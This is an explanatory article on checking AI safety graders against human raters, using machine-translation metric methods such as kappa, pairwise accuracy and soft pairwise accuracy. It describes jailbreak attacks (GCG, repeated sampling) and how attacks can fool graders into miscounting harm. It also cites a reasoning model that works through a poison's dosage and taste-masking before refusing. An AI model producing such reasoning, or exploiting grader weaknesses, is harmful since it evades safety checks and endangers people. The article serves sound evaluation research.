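# Validating AI safety graders against human raters with methods from machine translation evaluation

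## How translation researchers test automatic scores, and how safety graders are tested now

Developers test a language model for safety by giving it prompts that might draw out harmful or deceptive behaviour and counting how often that behaviour occurs. A large test produces more text than people can read, so a second language model or a smaller trained classifier usually labels the responses. This second model is called a safety grader, a judge or an auto-rater. Its mistakes can make the count wrong, so researchers need to compare its labels with human judgements. They call this comparison meta-evaluation because it evaluates an evaluation method.

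Machine translation researchers began scoring translations by computer in the early 2000s, because bilingual readers were too slow and expensive to consult after every change to a system. They have argued ever since about how far to trust the scores. They mostly want the scores to rank systems, for example to show whether a new system is better than the old one. Safety researchers often want a ranking too, such as which of two models is safer or which attack gets past a model's defences most often. The translation methods are therefore worth borrowing, though some of them are poorly suited to safety.

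### The yearly translation test

Translation researchers test automatic metrics mainly at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers choose source texts and cut them into segments, which used to be single sentences and are now longer passages. Every translation system in the test translates the same segments. Human annotators score the translations, and so does each automatic metric, without access to the human scores. The organisers then average each system's human scores and, separately, its scores from each metric.

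With 20 systems, this leaves two lists of 20 averages. The simplest way to compare them is pairwise accuracy, the share of the 190 possible pairs of systems in which the same system has the higher average in both lists. WMT now prefers a refinement, soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how statistically certain each pair's ranking is under the human scores and under the metric's scores. Both statistics measure system-level agreement. WMT separately measures item-level agreement ("segment-level" in translation papers), which is how well the metric's scores and the human scores agree on single translations.

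*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 48 automatic scorers. The data covered 16 language pairs, each in a single direction such as English to Czech, with output from around 20 translation systems per pair. Automatic metrics had helped to choose which systems' output to include, which is a weakness in data used to test such metrics. The organisers ran nine of the scorers as baselines for comparison, and research teams submitted another 27. The remaining twelve were general-purpose language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, which the organisers prompted for a score without extra training or worked examples. These twelve are the closest equivalent in translation to a typical safety grader.

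For 14 of the language pairs, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100 with a slider. For the other two, a formula turned the marked errors into a score. To save effort, annotators rated only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, and rated every selected system on each of those inputs. The 14 slider pairs received two independent sets of human ratings. Agreement between the two sets gives a human ceiling to compare the metrics with, but the second set arrived too late for most of the analysis.

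GPT-4.1 ordered systems most accurately, with an average pairwise accuracy of 0.849 over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. At that accuracy, it would put about 161 of 190 pairs of systems in the right order and reverse the other 29. The old metric chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human reference, scored lower at ordering systems (0.783) but much higher on WMT's measure of item-level accuracy (0.554 against GPT-4.1's 0.489). Lavie and colleagues found the item-level result surprising. They suggested that year's harder, longer and fewer segments as possible causes but did not settle on one.

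### What changed in 2026

WMT26 took place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. The organisers listed 21 language pairs for the evaluation task, several of them with little training data, such as English to Northern Sámi and English to Ligurian (WMT, 2026). They had also planned to include English to Korean and English to Japanese, but dropped both in July because they could not get human ratings for Korean and feared the same would happen with Japanese.

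Annotators now see three systems' translations at once, mark the errors, and score each translation from 0 to 100, as WMT (2026) specified for the score-prediction task. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that the texts in the translation task would come with additional instructions on how to translate them.

In 2025, professional translators wrote the reference translations from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. In 2026, the references were machine translations that either people had corrected or other software had selected.

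The most interesting addition for safety work is the task of deciding whether a translation is free of errors. The organisers score it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between two sets of binary labels. Most metrics produce a number, so entrants need a cut-off above which a translation counts as error-free. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, could tune theirs only on data from the older rating scheme, and could not know whether the best cut-off there would still be best under the new one. So they looked for a prompt whose Matthews correlation stayed high over a wide range of cut-offs, and accepted a slightly lower peak. Anyone who tunes a safety grader on one set of human labels and then uses it on another faces the same problem.

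The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the new findings paper, again with Lavie as first author, under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That is a big change from the year before, when Mistral 7B had a pairwise accuracy of 0.507, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

### Matching the parts

A safety grader typically receives a prompt, the tested model's response and a written description of what counts as harmful, and returns a label or a severity score. If the labels are yes-or-no, the model's harm rate is the share of its responses labelled harmful. Researchers call this share the attack success rate when they are testing an attack.

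| Translation research | Safety evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Translation system | Model, checkpoint, attack, or a model paired with an attack |
| Source segment | Prompt |
| Translation of one segment | Response |
| Metric | Grader |
| Human quality score, often 0 to 100 | Human harm label, often yes or no |
| Average score of a system | Harm rate |
| Reference translation | Usually nothing; the grader has a rubric |

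From here on, "system" means whatever is being ranked, in either field.

ChrF, in the last row of the table, did well in 2025 by comparing translations with a professional's version. A safety grader has no such reference answer, so the relevant translation results are those for scorers that work without one.

Harm labels also carry less information than quality scores. Organisers can learn something about a translation system from nearly every translation it produces. Well-trained models answer most test prompts harmlessly, and those answers do little to distinguish between them. If one model gives 5 harmful responses in 1,000 and another gives 10, their order depends on 15 responses out of 2,000, so a grader could label almost all the responses correctly and still rank the two models in the wrong order.

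The inputs also differ. WMT's source texts include news stories, social media posts and speech transcripts, while safety prompts often include jailbreaks, which people or programs write specifically to get past a model's training. A jailbreak that changes the style of a response may also change how the grader reads it. A milder version of this problem occurs in translation without an attacker. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) generated translations with 26 combinations of model and prompt and used automatic metrics to pick the best one for each document. A language identifier flagged the chosen translation as being in the wrong language in 154 of 3,277 cases, though in nine of these the identifier had itself confused Indonesian with Malay. Most of the 154 were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. An attacker who tries many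 prompts and keeps whatever the grader marks as a success is deliberately selecting in the same way, and will probably keep some of the grader's mistakes along with the real successes.

Human ratings are also less reliable for safety than for translation. A competent bilingual reader with the source text can usually tell whether a translation is right, but someone labelling a response about making a toxin may not know whether the procedure would work. Two annotators can also agree on every fact about a response and still disagree on whether it is acceptable.

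### How safety researchers check a grader now

Most checks of safety graders are done at the item level and use a few simple measures. Suppose people read 100 responses and label 10 of them harmful. The grader also flags 10, but people labeled only 6 of those harmful. Its true positive rate, the share of harmful responses that it flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags, is 4 out of 90, or about 4%.

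Grader and humans agree on 92 of the 100 responses. That sounds impressive until one notices that a grader which called everything harmless would agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise by chance. Two raters who each label a random 10% of responses harmful would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is the achieved improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

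κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Perfect agreement gives 1, and the grader that calls everything harmless gets 0. In this example, the humans and the grader both put the harm rate at 10%, even though they disagree about eight responses.

Researchers usually validate a safety grader by having a few people label a small sample of outputs, then reporting kappa or a similar coefficient. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chain of Risk*, a study of whether reasoning models write harmful things in their visible reasoning even when the final answer is safe. They ran 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded the reasoning and the answer separately, giving each a severity from 1 to 5 under twenty safety principles. Three human annotators also scored a sample of 80 outputs. The graders agreed with the humans at least as well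 as the humans agreed with each other. This was true for the correlation between scores, for exact matches on the 1-to-5 scale, and for verdicts of safe or unsafe.

This is decent evidence that the graders can recognise a harmful output. But the study's main findings are comparisons. Average severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answers for all 15 models, and the widest gap, for Gemini Pro 3.1, was 0.0278 points on the five-point scale. Graders that scored rambling reasoning slightly more harshly than polished answers would produce a gap of that size in every model. The validation sample of 80 outputs is too small to rule this out. Spread evenly across 15 models and two kinds of text, it would have fewer than three outputs per group. Scoring each output under twenty principles gives 1,600 scores, but they still come from 80 texts. The two graders were also among the 15 models under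 test, so each helped to score its own outputs.

The underlying phenomenon is surely real. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model works through a poison's dosage and ways to mask its taste before refusing to help, and the problem is clear without a kappa score. But the 80 outputs cannot support a ranking of the models or establish a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

Kappa is less stable in smaller samples. If a team checks its grader on 25 responses from each of two models, split about evenly between harmful and harmless, changing one label moves that model's kappa by roughly 0.08. The difference between 0.68 for one model and 0.76 for the other can therefore come from a single response. Two models also give only one pair to rank, and random guessing would rank it correctly half the time.

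## Why a grader can be right about single outputs and wrong about rankings, or the reverse

How accurate a grader has to be depends on how people use its labels. A developer choosing the safer of two models can use a grader that misses 3 in 10 harmful responses, as long as it misses the same share from both, because the safer model should still have the lower count. But if a company uses that grader to block harmful responses before users see them, 3 in 10 will get through, which is a serious problem.

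### What each use of a grader requires

| Use | What has to be true | Where to check agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking models or checkpoints | Error rates are about the same on every model | System level |
| Comparing attacks or defences | Error rates are about the same under every attack or defence | System level, counting each attack or defence as a system |
| Reporting a harm rate | The error rates are known, so that researchers can correct the count | Item level, on outputs like those in the test |
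| Catching single outputs | The grader flags most harmful outputs and few harmless ones | Item level |
| Training a model against the grader | Single scores are right, and stay right as the model changes | Item level, repeated during training |
| Saving on human labels | Grader and humans agree about which system did better on a given prompt, and by how much | Item level, on differences between systems |

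Translation researchers have long separated some of these uses. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, pointed out that developers choose model designs and settings by comparing systems' average scores, so the relevant check is system-level correlation. Someone who wants to train a system on a metric's scores needs the metric to be right about single translations. For translation into English, BLEU, an old metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, correlated with human scores at above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the item level.

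Researchers with only a few systems tend to check single outputs, because there are many more of them. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, compared three metrics with three kinds of human rating for nine text-generation systems. Only one of the nine correlations was statistically significant at the system level, while all nine were significant at the item level, with about 2,000 texts. Most of the item-level correlations were moderate (0.49 to 0.59). A significant item-level result may mostly reflect the size of the sample, and it doesn't show whether the metric can rank systems correctly.

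A grader that is better at ranking systems can be worse at spotting bad outputs. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer identified disastrous translations, those that people scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which is high only if a scorer finds most of the disasters and flags little else, and chose the cut-off that gave each scorer its highest F1. For English to Bhojpuri, where some systems had produced a mixture of languages, GPT-4.1 reached 39% and a second human annotator 78%. COMETKiwi, a trained metric from 2022, reached 58%, although it was far worse than GPT-4.1 at ranking systems.

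### From the true harm rate to the graded rate

Let *h* be the true harm rate of a model. The grader's count contains the harmful responses that it catches, which make up TPR × *h* of all responses, and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake, which make up FPR × (1 − *h*). (TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.) Adding the two and rearranging gives

graded rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *h*

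A model's expected graded rate is a straight-line function of its true rate of harmful outputs. The line starts at the false positive rate (FPR), for a model that is never harmful, and its slope is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the FPR. If these rates are the same for every model and TPR is larger than FPR, all the models lie on the same rising line, so a more harmful model has a higher expected graded rate even if the grader is poor. If the rates differ between models, each model has its own line and the order can reverse.

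Suppose model X responds harmfully to 5% of prompts and model Y to 10%. Two graders label the same number of responses from each:

| | TPR | FPR on X | FPR on Y | Graded rate, X | Graded rate, Y | Labels correct | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader 1 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 16% | 88.5% | 0.42 |
| Grader 2 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 12.1% | 10.8% | 94.6% | 0.68 |

Grader 2 catches more of the harm and raises fewer false alarms on both models, so anyone who validated the two graders in the usual way, with a pooled sample and a kappa score, would choose it. But it ranks the models in the wrong order. It flags 12.1% of X's responses, of which 4.5 points are real harm and 7.6 are false alarms. It flags only 10.8% of Y's, of which 9 points are real harm and 1.8 are false alarms.

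False positives matter this much because most responses are harmless. With Grader 2's other error rates held fixed, the order flips once the false positive rate on X passes about 6.6%. Missed harm has a weaker effect. If the false positive rate were 2% on both models and the grader caught 90% of X's harmful responses, the order would flip only if it caught fewer than 46% of Y's. When harm is rare, people checking a grader should look most closely at the harmless responses it flags. When an attack succeeds most of the time, missed harm matters more.

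A poor grader can preserve the order of two models only on average, and if its slope is shallow, detecting the difference between them takes many more responses. With a perfect grader, the expected gap between X and Y would be statistically significant at about 210 responses per model. Grader 1 shrinks the gap from 5 points to 3, which raises that number to about 1,060. A grader that flags 15% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones would also rank X and Y correctly in expectation, but it would need about 114,000. With Grader 2, more data makes the wrong ranking look more certain, and at about 4,600 responses per model the expected gap is statistically significant in the wrong direction.

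*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for attack success rates. It also shows that a grader can be equally accurate on every model and still produce false differences between them. In its example, an attack has a true success rate of 50% on each of two models, and the grader labels 80% of responses correctly for both, but the graded success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

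In one real case of uneven error, researchers noticed that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which both a rule-based grader and one built on GPT-4 often labelled harmful. The graders rarely made this mistake on other models.

### What averaging removes

The difference between random and systematic error is easier to show with translation scores, because they run from 0 to 100. Suppose a scorer is typically 20 points too high or too low on a single translation, at random. Its average over 400 translations will typically be off by only 1 point, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But if the scorer also gives one system's translations 3 extra points because of their style, those 3 points remain in the average no matter how many translations it scores.

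With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes do not cancel when harm is rare, because a grader has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a harmful output. Grader 1 reports 13% for a model whose true rate is 5%, and a larger sample would not change that. The mistakes shift every model's rate according to the same linear formula, so the ranking stays correct but the rates themselves are wrong. Researchers need human labels to correct the rates.

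The WMT25 results fit this account. The item-level score measures how often a scorer and a human agree on which of two systems' translations of the same source text is better, or that they tie. GPT-4.1 ranked first at ordering systems but 18th at the item level, where the string-matching metric chrF ranked second. Claude 4 ranked second at the system level, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.833, but 31st at the item level, with a score of 0.352. The language models may have made large errors that affected all systems equally, while chrF made smaller errors that favoured some systems. Lavie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

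Search-engine research shows a similar pattern. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that rankings of search systems were fairly robust to the labelling method, even though agreement between language models' labels and human labels was only 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured both kinds of error. They took 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT data for 2016 to 2019 and repeatedly resampled the translations and human ratings. BLEU disagreed with the human order on 14.1% of pairs. Bias accounted for 12.7 of those percentage points, which BLEU would still get wrong with unlimited translations and perfectly measured human scores. The limited number of translations added only 0.7 points, so testing on many more translations would have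 corrected few of BLEU's mistakes.

Human ratings had the opposite weakness in that study. Wei and Jia assumed that human scores were unbiased, but a small sample could still rank systems in the wrong order by chance. Some metrics ranked systems more accurately than the human ratings did when there were few ratings or two systems were close in quality. A safety team with 50 human labels per model should be careful about treating the human ranking as the truth. It also has less reason to assume that its raters are unbiased.

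Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, found a translation metric that behaved like Grader 2. XCOMET, the best metric at WMT in 2023, correlated well with human scores on single items (0.65) for Chinese to English. But an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the system that people ranked first and −10.2 for the one they ranked last, on a scale where 0 means no errors. XCOMET ranked that last system 12th instead of 15th. It also ranked a system called Online-A eighth instead of sixth, because it scored Online-A almost exactly right but overrated the two systems just below. A model that a safety grader scores accurately can drop in the ranking for the same reason.

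Training against the scorer is one source of systematic error. Some systems at WMT25 had been tuned on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, the soft pairwise accuracy of COMET22, a trained metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. A developer who trains one model against a safety grader and then uses that grader to compare that model with others should expect similar distortion.

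### A test with current language models

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a test closer to safety grading, although it concerned which response people preferred. The test used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Five language models judged the same pairs of responses. The test covered nine systems, which gives 36 pairs of systems to put in order.

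| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Pairs ordered as humans did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

Every kappa is low, yet two of the judges ranked the systems almost as people did. A low kappa is weaker evidence against a judge here because each human label is one user's vote, and another user might have voted differently. Flash-Lite was more consistent than the voters. Twenty-five of its verdicts were enough to reproduce the overall human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, while eight of those pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

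Luna did badly for a different reason. On 16 of the 23 pairs, it failed to settle on the human preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. It also favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, an error that more verdicts would not correct.

Han and Kim found the bias by comparing the judges' preferences with the voters' separately for each company's systems. The ranking scores alone could not have revealed it, because every real judge's score fell within the range for simulated judges that made the same number of mistakes at random. With only nine systems, a bad ranking could come from bias or chance.

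### When attack success rates can be compared

Uneven error is only one reason a comparison of attacks can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues say two attack success rates can be compared only if the rates measure comparable things (conceptual coherence) and the measurements are valid.

Their main example of the first problem is a comparison between two attacks on Llama 2. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, and the comparison used one response per prompt. Generation Exploitation varies the settings used to sample responses. It produced 392 responses per prompt, and a classifier picked the most promising one for the grader. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. This comparison would have been unfair even with a perfect grader, because an attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once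 in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without using any attack. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt at a high temperature, which makes responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% on the same model, with a similar number of tries and a slightly different grader.

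Repeated tries also give a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it would report a false success on 98% of prompts after 392 tries. Real mistakes on the same prompt are probably correlated, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a false positive rate measured on single responses is a poor guide to how often the grader will wrongly credit an attack that keeps the best of hundreds.

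The second condition, valid measurement, can fail before grading begins. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from the earlier study that were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

The attack can also cause a grader to fail. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a prompt, which may lead to garbled responses that a grader mistakes for harmful ones. In one published case, a grader flagged responses that contained only a placeholder or an end-of-text symbol, and the researchers had to filter them out.

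Changing the grader can reverse a ranking. For one jailbreak, a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. If each grader had the same error rates on both models, then by the formula the two graders should have agreed on the order, apart from sampling noise. So unless chance explains the reversal, either the graders used different definitions of success or at least one of them erred more on one model than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each model and each attack.

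### Using an uneven grader with human labels

A grader that ranks models wrongly can still be useful to a team that has some human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes how to combine human and metric scores when comparing two translation systems. People score both systems' outputs on a small set of inputs, and the automatic metric scores those and a much larger set. The human scores show the error in the metric's estimate of the difference between the systems, and the researchers subtract that error from the estimate on the larger set. The result is unbiased even if the metric favours one system.

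This lets the team reach the same precision with fewer human labels. When the larger set is very large, the fraction of labels saved is about *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the human and automatic score differences on the same input. With a correlation of 0.63, the team needs about 40% fewer labels.

Applying this to models X and Y reverses which grader is better. If harm and grading mistakes occur independently on the two models, Grader 1 would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 20% and Grader 2 by about 50%. Grader 2 is therefore much better for helping people rank the models, even though it is worse at ranking them by itself.

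## Choosing the statistic that measures agreement

A team that has human harm rates for several models, and a grader's harm rates for the same models, needs a number for how well the two lists match. Researchers use several statistics for this, and they can disagree badly about the same data. Take six models:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm rate, human labels | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 40% |
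| Harm rate, grader | 6% | 5% | 8% | 4% | 7% | 45% |

Agreement here is either nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on the statistic.

### Four coefficients on the same six models

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely the models lie to a straight line when one plots graded rates (*g*) against human rates (*h*). For each model, take the distance of *h* from the human average (10.8) and the distance of *g* from the grader's average (12.5), and multiply the two distances. Then add up the products and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

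r = Σ(h − h̄)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²] = 1,139.5 / √(1,040.8 × 1,277.5) ≈ 0.99

Model F contributes 948 of the 1,139.5. It is so far from the other five models that a line through F and the middle of their cluster fits well, however those five are arranged within the cluster.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. From safest to most harmful, people rank the models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, while the grader ranks them 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, 6. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties,

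ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.49

Pairwise accuracy (PA) and Kendall's τ both work from the 15 possible pairs of models. The grader orders ten pairs as people do and reverses five (A–B, A–D, B–D, C–D and C–E), so PA is 10/15, or 0.67. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, or 10/15 − 5/15 = 0.33. Without ties, every pair that is not right is wrong, which gives

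τ = PA − (1 − PA) = 2 × PA − 1

The two statistics therefore always rank graders in the same order, but guessing gives a τ of 0 and a PA of 0.5. Readers could easily miss that a τ of 0.33 in one paper and a PA of 0.67 in another describe equally good graders.

For someone choosing the safer of two models, 0.99 is the misleading number. The grader correctly ranks all five pairs that include F, but only five of the other ten, which is no better than chance.

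Pearson's correlation (*r*) is a defensible choice in principle. If a grader has the same error rates on every model, its rates plotted against the human rates lie on a straight line apart from sampling noise, and with enough responses *r* will be close to 1. But *r* can also be close to 1 when the grader's error rates vary widely between models, if one model is far from the rest.

### Why WMT changed its statistic three times

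Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, trace WMT's choice of correlation statistic back to 2007. The organisers began with Spearman because it assumes less about the data than Pearson. By 2013 they were unhappy that it ignored how far apart the systems' scores were. In the six-model example, swapping C and D, whose human rates differ by one point, would lower a grader's Spearman correlation as much as swapping E and F, whose rates differ by 32 points.

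The organisers switched to Pearson in 2014 for that reason. In 2020, other researchers showed that a few outlying systems could have an outsized effect on the correlation. The organisers adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021, which limits the effect of outliers and is closer to how developers use metrics. However, it revived the 2013 complaint, because it penalises a reversed pair equally whether the two systems are nearly identical or far apart.

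Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), adopted in 2024, attempts to fix this without restoring the influence of outliers. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes that year's changes, which also removed Pearson from the official evaluation and were meant to judge metrics by how people use them in practice. Outside WMT, IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition for scorers of translated speech, also uses SPA at the system level.

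### Starting from the decision

The 2021 switch drew on an argument in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked at Microsoft, where developers regularly had to decide whether to replace the current translation system with a new one. For that decision, the most important information from a metric is which of the two systems scores higher. The researchers therefore measured how often the system with the higher metric score was also the one human raters preferred.

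The researchers had an unusually large collection of human ratings, with 2.3 million judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems in 101 languages. Annotators rated two to four systems at a time, usually on about 500 sentences. The researchers compared only systems that the same annotators had rated under the same conditions, which left 3,344 pairs.

They also had a technical reason to avoid correlations. Some metrics produced larger score differences for some languages than for others, so a correlation over all the pairs would have mixed several scales. The direction of a difference doesn't depend on the scale. The same problem arises with a safety grader that is stricter about weapons than about harassment. A team can count the correctly ordered pairs of models within each category of harm and then pool the counts, without assuming that a five-point gap means the same thing for weapons as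 for harassment.

The table shows how often two of the metrics, COMET and BLEU, agreed with people. COMET is a trained metric and was the best of the twelve tested, while BLEU is an old metric that matches words.

| Pairs of systems included | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human difference significant at 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
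| Human difference significant at 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Human *p* between 0.001 and 0.05 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |

*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes meta-evaluation as measuring agreement across a fixed pool of systems. The table shows how much the pool matters, since COMET's accuracy is 83% or 99% depending on which pairs are counted. A safety grader's pairwise accuracy is hard to interpret unless the report also gives how many of the pairs people could tell apart.

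Kocmi and colleagues then tried relying on a metric only when its score difference was statistically significant. COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1%, and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. But this excluded many pairs where COMET's difference was not significant, and people had found a significant difference in 17.3% of those. Similarly, if a safety team's grader shows no significant difference between an old checkpoint and a new one, that is weak evidence that the new one is as safe.

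The study also suggests that a metric can look more accurate when it is tested on models it helped select. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human raters. On 161 pairs of Microsoft's own successive models, BLEU agreed with people 99.4% of the time, more than any other metric. On 246 pairs that compared a Microsoft model with an outside system, BLEU agreed with people 90.7% of the time and COMET 98.4%. The likely explanation is that the developers had already used BLEU to reject the models on which it would have disagreed with people. Kocmi and colleagues call this evidence indirect, because a sound conclusion would require people and other metrics to score the rejected models too. They also suggest that the pairs selected with BLEU might instead be easier for every metric. Still, a lab that picks checkpoints with its safety grader and then validates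 the grader on those checkpoints should expect inflated agreement with human raters.

### How soft pairwise accuracy works

For each pair of models, SPA compares two p-values, one computed from the human labels and one from the grader's. It is an average over all pairs:

SPA = average of (1 − |p_human − p_grader|)

Each p-value comes from a one-sided test of whether the first model in the pair is safer than the second. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first model is safer, a value near 1 is strong evidence that the second is, and 0.5 is evidence for neither.

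Thompson and colleagues compute p-values with a paired permutation test. They take both models' labels on the same prompts and calculate the difference between the models' harm rates. Then, for each prompt, they swap the two models' labels with probability one half, which produces a difference that could have arisen if the models were equally safe. They repeat this shuffle 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. Because they swap labels only within a prompt, each shuffled model still has one response to every prompt, so neither gets an easier set.

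| Human *p* | Grader *p* | Credit under SPA | Credit under PA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1 or 0 |

In the first row, the human labels give good evidence that the first model is safer, and the grader's labels point the same way but only weakly. PA gives full credit and SPA gives 0.74. In the last row, people cannot separate the models at all, yet the grader's labels make the first look clearly safer. PA would give the grader 1 or 0, depending on which model a trivial difference in the human labels happened to favor, while SPA gives about half credit either way.

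With yes-or-no labels, only the prompts on which the two models differ can affect the p-value, because swapping two identical labels changes nothing. Suppose the models differ on 32 prompts, with only the first harmful on 12 and only the second harmful on 20. The p-value is the probability of at least 20 heads in 32 fair coin flips, about 0.11, whether the validation set has 100 prompts or 10,000. Two well-behaved models will both respond harmlessly to most prompts, so even a large validation set may contain very little evidence about which is safer.

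Yes-or-no labels also cause a problem that rarely arises with translation scores. The p-value counts ties, which are shuffles that give the same difference as the real labels, and these are common when few responses are harmful. If a grader labels two models identically on every prompt, every shuffle gives a difference of zero, and the p-value is 1 instead of 0.5. SPA would then treat the identical labels as certain evidence that the second model is safer. Counting each tie as half solves this, and also lowers the p-value in the example above from 0.11 to 0.08. A team should use the same rule for the human labels and the grader's.

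### What counts as a good SPA

Like PA, SPA is about 0.5 for a poor grader, not zero. A grader that picked the winner of every pair at random, with complete confidence, would average exactly 0.5 however certain the human labels were. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues included a deliberately inadequate scorer that used only the source text, and it had an SPA of 0.509.

A useless grader can still score above 0.5, though. If a grader's labels showed no difference between any two models, its p-value would be 0.5 for every pair. It would earn half credit where the human labels were decisive and full credit where they were not. When harm is rare and the human sample is small, the human labels will not be decisive for many pairs.

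SPA also depends on the number of prompts. Here are approximate values for the six models above, assuming that harm occurs independently on each model:

| Prompts per model | SPA |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 |

The harm rates are the same in every row, so the grader does not get worse. With 100 prompts, most of its reversals are too uncertain to lower SPA much. With more prompts they become clear errors, until SPA equals PA. At 100 prompts, a grader that never finds a difference would score about 0.64, not far below the real grader. An SPA of 0.78 from a small validation and 0.69 from a large one therefore do not show that the first grader is better. Both p-values should also come from the same responses. If the grader labels 5,000 responses per model and people label 100, even a perfect grader will get a lower SPA because its results are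 more certain than the human ones.

### What SPA gained and what it ignores

SPA's main benefit is in telling metrics apart. Thompson and colleagues compared it with PA on six data sets from WMT 2022 and 2023, each with 12 to 15 translation systems and 20 to 25 metrics. They found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics with SPA than with PA.

One reason to prefer soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to pairwise accuracy (PA) is that PA can take few distinct values. For English to German in 2022, there were 14 systems and so 91 pairs. PA gave the 21 metrics only 11 different scores, with five metrics tied on one of them, while SPA gave each metric a different score. A safety team with six models has just 15 pairs, so each reversed pair moves PA by almost 7 percentage points. SPA also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the systems, and its confidence intervals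 were narrower.

At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues computed both statistics for the same scorers. The values were nearly identical (GPT-4.1 had 0.849 under both), but SPA divided the scorers into 20 rank clusters and PA into only 10. A cluster is roughly a group of scorers that the significance test could not distinguish.

Thompson and colleagues showed that SPA gives steadier and finer results than PA, which is a good reason to prefer it for comparing several candidate graders. They couldn't show that SPA puts metrics in a more correct order because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows the true order. For a team with a single grader and a handful of models, the choice matters less, and PA is easier to explain.

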